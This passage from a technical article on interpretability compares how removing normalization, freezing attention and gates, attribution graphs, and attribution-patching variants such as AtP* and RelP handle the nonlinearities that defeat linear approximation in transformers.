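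Either penalty could also interfere with calibration. Without normalization, a model could express uncertainty by making the final vector shorter, which would shrink all the logits just as a confidence neuron used to. Both penalties discourage this by pushing all tokens towards the same scale. Heimersheim's earlier version of GPT-2 Small had neither penalty, so measuring its calibration could help separate the effect of the penalty from that of removing normalization. The conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

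### The first token loses its long vector

In both the original GPT-2 Medium and the control, attention in the third layer lengthens the first token's vector from about 500 to about 3,600. In the version without normalization, the vector's length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to that of other tokens.

Of all the changes after normalization is removed, the shortening of the first-token vector is the easiest to attribute to the removal itself. Fine-tuning alone can't be the cause, because the control keeps its long first-token vector. The penalty encourages equal lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it. A constant scale doesn't compensate for overlong vectors, so fine-tuning strongly favors shortening them.

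Normalization can make a very long vector useful by turning it into a nearly constant one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) studied tokens whose vectors have a few extremely large entries in the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks add these entries, and late blocks cancel them. In between, normalization scales the whole vector down, which leaves the other entries so small that the result is nearly the same each time. For instance, if a vector of length 3,600 has an ordinary part of length 500, that part is only 14% as long as the whole vector after normalization.

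Attention heads can use a token with this nearly constant vector as an attention sink, which attracts a large share of attention whether or not it is relevant. Several of the block's nonlinear operations contribute to this. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values come mainly from the multiplication in the gated MLP, whose activation function is close to a straight line for these tokens. Normalization then makes the vector nearly constant, and the queries, keys and softmax direct attention to the token.

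Attention sinks do not require long vectors, since most of the sinks remain when the long vectors are removed. Baroni and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention. The share of such heads fell from 55.3% in the original GPT-2 Medium to 45.3% without normalization, a relative fall of 18%, while the peak length of the first token's vector fell by more than 85%. They compare this share only with the original model's, so some of the drop could come from fine-tuning.

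Sun and colleagues similarly found that changing how a model uses normalization can suppress the extreme values while attention sinks remain, and that suppressing either one need not make the model worse at predicting text. A likely reason sinks can remain in GPT-2 is that the model adds a learned vector for each position to the stream, so heads can recognize the first position without an unusually long vector.

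Long vectors may also matter more for training than for the finished model's predictions. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that in pre-norm models, a vector's length has only a limited direct effect on what the sublayers compute, because they receive the vector after normalization. The paper proposes that extreme activations regulate gradients instead. In the backward pass, normalization divides gradients by the vector's scale, so a vector seven times as long receives gradients through it that are about a seventh as large. This could protect a token that many heads attend to, since it receives gradients from many positions. If this is the main benefit, it would help explain why a trained GPT-2 can lose its long first-token vector with so little effect on its predictions.

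## Freezing all three at once, and which one defeats linear approximation

Unlike removing normalization by fine-tuning, freezing doesn't change a model's weights, and it can handle all three nonlinear operations at once. The frozen model easily matches the original's output on the text that supplied the frozen values, but predicting what happens when something changes is harder. Tests of such predictions are the most direct evidence about which operation makes linear approximation fail, and their results differ on which one it is.

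### The detached Jacobian

Golden computes the Jacobian of a language model's output with respect to its input vectors, but tells the software to treat three things as constants when it differentiates: the normalization scales, the attention patterns and the activated half of each gated MLP. The forward pass stays the same. The result is the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input vector $x_i$:

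$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i$$

The frozen map has no constant term because the models in the study have no biases in their linear layers. In a model with biases, such as GPT-2, the map would be affine.

The standard deviation of the reconstruction error was about $10^{-6}$ of the output's in 32-bit arithmetic and about $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. An error that depends this strongly on the number format is mostly rounding error. In exact arithmetic, the reconstruction would be perfect for any model of this type, however nonlinear.

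Matching one output is also easy. At $x = 2$, $e^x$ and $3.69x$ are both about 7.4. For vectors, the matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ always sends $x$ to $y$. The detached Jacobian is more informative than this matrix because it combines the model's weights with values recorded as it processes the text. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", where Llama 3.2 3B's most likely next word was "most", Golden found that a few directions dominated each token's matrix. The main output directions decoded to words such as "most" and "one", and the input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with others that had no clear connection to the prompt.

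The function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ shows why none of this makes the model nearly linear. Freezing the sigmoid leaves a different slope at each input:

| Input | Output | Slope with the sigmoid frozen | True derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.091 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.091 |

The frozen slope is more than seven times as large at 2 as at −2. At −2 it also has the wrong sign, since raising the input slightly lowers the output, while the frozen version predicts an increase.

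In a gated MLP, the matrix also depends on which factors we freeze. A hidden neuron with SwiGLU computes $p \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(p) \cdot q$, where $p$ and $q$ are two projections of the same vector. If $p = 2$ and $q = 3$, its output is 5.28. Golden freezes everything except $q$, which leaves $1.762q$. Freezing $q$ and the sigmoid instead would leave $2.642p$. Both give 5.28, but Golden's version attributes the output only to the features that feed $q$, so a feature that only opens the gate gets no credit. The directions that Golden decoded therefore depend partly on this choice.

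### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs also rely on frozen attention patterns and normalization scales, but Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explored this kind of network, which is wider than the MLP and trained to imitate it while using only a few of its own hidden units, or features, at a time. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

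To study a prompt, they build a copy of the model in three steps:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalization scales and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's imitation, plus a constant error term equal to whatever the imitation missed.
3. Trace how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, using only linear paths through the residual stream and the value paths of attention heads.

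If a feature has activation $a_s$ and the linear paths from it to a later feature have total weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. The edges into a feature add up to its input before its activation function. These direct effects between features are linear. The copy as a whole is still nonlinear because the activation functions are not frozen, so a change can switch features on or off.

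The error terms guarantee that the copy matches the original model's output on that prompt, so the match is no more a test of the method than Golden's small error is. In a harder test, the transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model without any error terms, and attention and normalization worked as usual. It picked the same next token as the original in about half the cases. (The test prompts excluded those where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.)

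The error terms can also hide important steps, because the graph doesn't show what causes them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude refused a malware request with scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't find what triggered the refusal.

They also tested how well the copy predicts the effects of changes by perturbing the residual stream at one position in both models and comparing how later activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, where identical changes would score 1 and 0. The mismatch grew over further layers: the directions diverged gradually, but the sizes could become very different.

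Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization scales cause the errors in size. This is plausible, because the original model divides a longer vector by a larger scale, while the copy passes it on at full length. Attention can't explain the mismatch, since they froze the patterns in both models. But the transcoders could also contribute, since the errors in size were worse with larger transcoders, which frozen normalization alone wouldn't explain. Recomputing the normalization scales in the copy would help separate the two causes.

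The graphs do better for individual features. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Like the graphs, these experiments held attention patterns fixed, so they could not detect effects that work by redirecting attention. Such effects can be important. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer to features on the letter "B" in the prompt, but didn't show how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct. The later QK attributions address this gap.

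### Where attribution patching fails

Attribution patching freezes nothing. It estimates the effect of copying an activation from one run into another by multiplying the difference between the two activations by an ordinary gradient:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $m$ is the quantity being measured, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the gradient comes from the run that receives the new activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every patch at once, whereas activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each. *Attribution Patching* estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for all the heads in GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt.

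The estimates in GPT-2 Small were good for attention heads (including their queries, keys and values) but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. Nanda offers two explanations besides normalization. The first MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, so patching it replaces one word's identity with another's, and there may be no smooth path between the two. A whole residual stream vector also carries many features, and a gradient adds up their separate effects but misses their interactions.

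Baroni and colleagues tested the explanation based on normalization using 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary type, with varying names, places and objects. They patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small and compared the version without normalization with the fine-tuned control. For each layer, they added up the absolute errors over all token positions and calculated how much smaller the total was without normalization. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the estimates were slightly worse without normalization.

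With only twelve layers, this average is compatible with no change. If the layers were independent, its standard error would be about 0.024. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the nonlinear operations other than normalization. This must be true of the model without normalization, since those are the only nonlinear operations it has. It is less certain for the original GPT-2, because fine-tuning also changed the attention layers and MLPs. Removing normalization may have eliminated one error while the adapted weights made another larger. The test also covers only one small model and one type of sentence.

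### Recomputing the softmax

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) looked for components that attribution patching wrongly rates as unimportant. These misses are more harmful than false alarms because researchers can check the highest-ranked components with real activation patching but may never look at the rest. In Pythia-12B, many of the missed components were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed where a head attended, as we would expect if saturated softmaxes were hiding their effects.

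Their correction calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses a gradient only for everything after them:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial A}$$

In the earlier example, a head's score gap between two positions falls from 6 to −2. The weight on one position drops by 0.878, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.020. If each unit of attention weight adds 2 logits, the ordinary estimate of the effect is −0.04 logits and the corrected one is −1.76. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

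The first change produced most of the improvement among attention components in Pythia-12B. The second addresses cancellation, which can occur when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.001. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. The method with both changes is called AtP\*.

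These results are compatible with Nanda's finding that the estimates for queries and keys were good. He studied one task in a much smaller model, where fewer of the relevant heads may have been saturated. The results also don't explain the poor estimates for the residual stream. A query or key affects the output only through the softmax, but a stream vector also feeds the value paths, the MLPs and the next block's stream. The correction applies to patches of queries and keys, so it doesn't measure how much saturation contributes to errors for other components.

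### Changing the gradient rules

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but changes how the gradient passes through the nonlinear operations. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs. One rule freezes the normalization scale, and another freezes the gate in the activation function, such as the sigmoid in $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. An optional third rule freezes attention patterns.

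In gated MLPs, a further rule halves the gradient through a product. Without this rule, multiplying each input of $pq$ by its gradient gives $pq$ for both $p$ and $q$, so the credits add up to twice the output. Halving the gradients makes the credits add up to the output and, unlike Golden's choice, splits the credit equally between the two factors.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts. The table shows how closely each method's estimates correlated with real activation patching in five of their eight models. The value for attribution patching comes before each arrow and the value for RelP after it.

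| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. A few very bad estimates can sharply lower a correlation, so the low correlations for MLP outputs don't necessarily mean attribution patching fails for most MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP was the clearest failure. RelP's estimates were still poor in Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test.

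This experiment did not use the rule for attention, so the improvements in GPT-2 and Pythia came entirely from freezing normalization scales and activation gates, not from correcting for saturated softmaxes. Since removing normalization did not help in Baroni and colleagues' test, the activation gates are the obvious candidate for most of the improvement. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the two rules separately, so this inference combines results from different models and different measures. They measured correlation, which ignores overall scale, whereas Baroni and colleagues measured absolute error. Estimates that were all half the true effect would correlate perfectly with it but have large absolute errors.

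It may seem odd that freezing a gate can work better than the correct derivative. The reason is that patches are often large. Here is what happens with $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ when a patch changes $x$:

| Change in $x$ | True change in output | Gradient estimate | Estimate with the sigmoid frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.1 | +0.109 | +0.109 | +0.088 |
| 2 to 3 | +1.10 | +1.09 | +0.88 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
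| 2 to −2 | −2.00 | −4.36 | −3.52 |
| −2 to 2 | +2.00 | −0.36 | +0.48 |

The gradient is the slope at the starting point, while the frozen slope is the average slope between zero and the starting point. The gradient is more accurate for small steps, and the frozen slope is exact when a patch sets the input to zero. In the last row, the gradient gives an estimate with the wrong sign, while the frozen slope gives one with the right sign that is much too small.

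The last two rows also show that the estimate depends on which run supplies the frozen values. Both changes have a true size of 2, but their frozen estimates have sizes 3.52 and 0.48. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes its gradients from the corrupted prompt, the one with the key word changed, because it estimates the effect of copying activations into that run. An estimate for copying in the opposite direction could rank the same components differently.

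### When freezing attention helps

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use RelP, but they freeze the attention patterns too. To test which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B make a verb agree with its subject, they rank the neurons, keep the top ones and set all others to their average values. With RelP's ranking, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

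In almost all settings, RelP beat integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. With enough points, integrated gradients gives exactly the effect of patching one neuron alone, because integrating a derivative gives the total change. RelP's better circuits therefore don't show that it estimates single patches more accurately. The circuit test changes many neurons together, and a method could predict that joint effect better without being more accurate on single patches.

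Freezing attention patterns avoids errors in the softmax gradient but leaves out real changes in attention, so whether it helps probably depends on the task. For subject–verb agreement, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that changes in attention patterns accounted for a relatively small share of the effect of learned directions. In the John-and-Mary task, where late heads attend depends on information about which name is repeated, so freezing their patterns would remove part of the effect that the estimate is supposed to capture.

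The methods treat the three sources as follows:

| Method | Attention patterns | MLPs | Normalization scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attribution Patching* | gradient | gradient | gradient |
| Kramár and colleagues | recomputed for query and key patches, then gradient | gradient | gradient |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | gradient | gate frozen, products halved | frozen |
| Arora and colleagues | frozen | gate frozen, products halved | frozen |
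| Golden | frozen | activated half frozen | frozen |
| Ameisen and colleagues | frozen | transcoder plus constant error | frozen |

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) likewise freezes all three sources in Pythia models, but it uses the resulting linear estimate only to choose candidate neurons, which it then tests with real interventions. This is sensible because the interventions can identify false positives, although they can't recover neurons the estimate missed.

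The closest thing to a test of individual rules comes from models of gene activity in single cells. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) identified the most faithful combination of rules for each of three architectures. All three combinations froze the normalization scale, two also froze the activation gate, and one halved the gradient through products. This suggests the best set of rules varies between models. It doesn't show how much each rule contributes, and language models may behave differently.

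### What these tests cannot separate

The tests disagree partly because they patch different things. Kramár and colleagues' correction applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax, and they found that the softmax was the main problem. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched stream vectors and layer outputs and obtained large gains without correcting the softmax. The nonlinear operation closest to the patch may matter most. If so, the main source of error depends on what is patched.

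The sources also interact. Suppose a patch raises a head's attention weight on a position from 0.1 to 0.9 and also raises the value it reads there from 1 to 3. Their product rises by 2.6, from 0.1 to 2.7. The change in weight alone would add 0.8 and the change in value alone would add 0.2, so the remaining 1.6 appears only when both change. Calculating the new attention weight exactly but otherwise using a gradient gives an estimate of 1.0, so most of the error remains, and none of it comes from the softmax. Nanda therefore counts the multiplication of values by attention weights as a separate source of nonlinearity.

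Errors can also cancel. If normalization makes an estimate 0.3 too low and an MLP makes it 0.3 too high, correcting only one makes the estimate worse. Baroni and colleagues' result is compatible with such cancellation, so it doesn't prove that normalization contributed nothing in the original model.

The ranking may also change with the size of the patch. For a tiny patch, the gradient is accurate for every source of nonlinearity, and freezing a gate or a normalization scale can only add error. As the patch grows, the gradient may become inaccurate at different patch sizes for the softmax, the activation function and normalization.

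A more conclusive experiment would use one unmodified model and try all eight combinations of freezing or not freezing each of the three sources in the gradient, since changing one at a time can miss interactions. It would also vary the patch size, for example by moving an activation 1%, 10% and 100% of the way from one run to the other, and compare every estimate with the true effect. Testing queries, layer outputs and whole stream vectors separately would show whether the main source of error depends on what the patch replaces.
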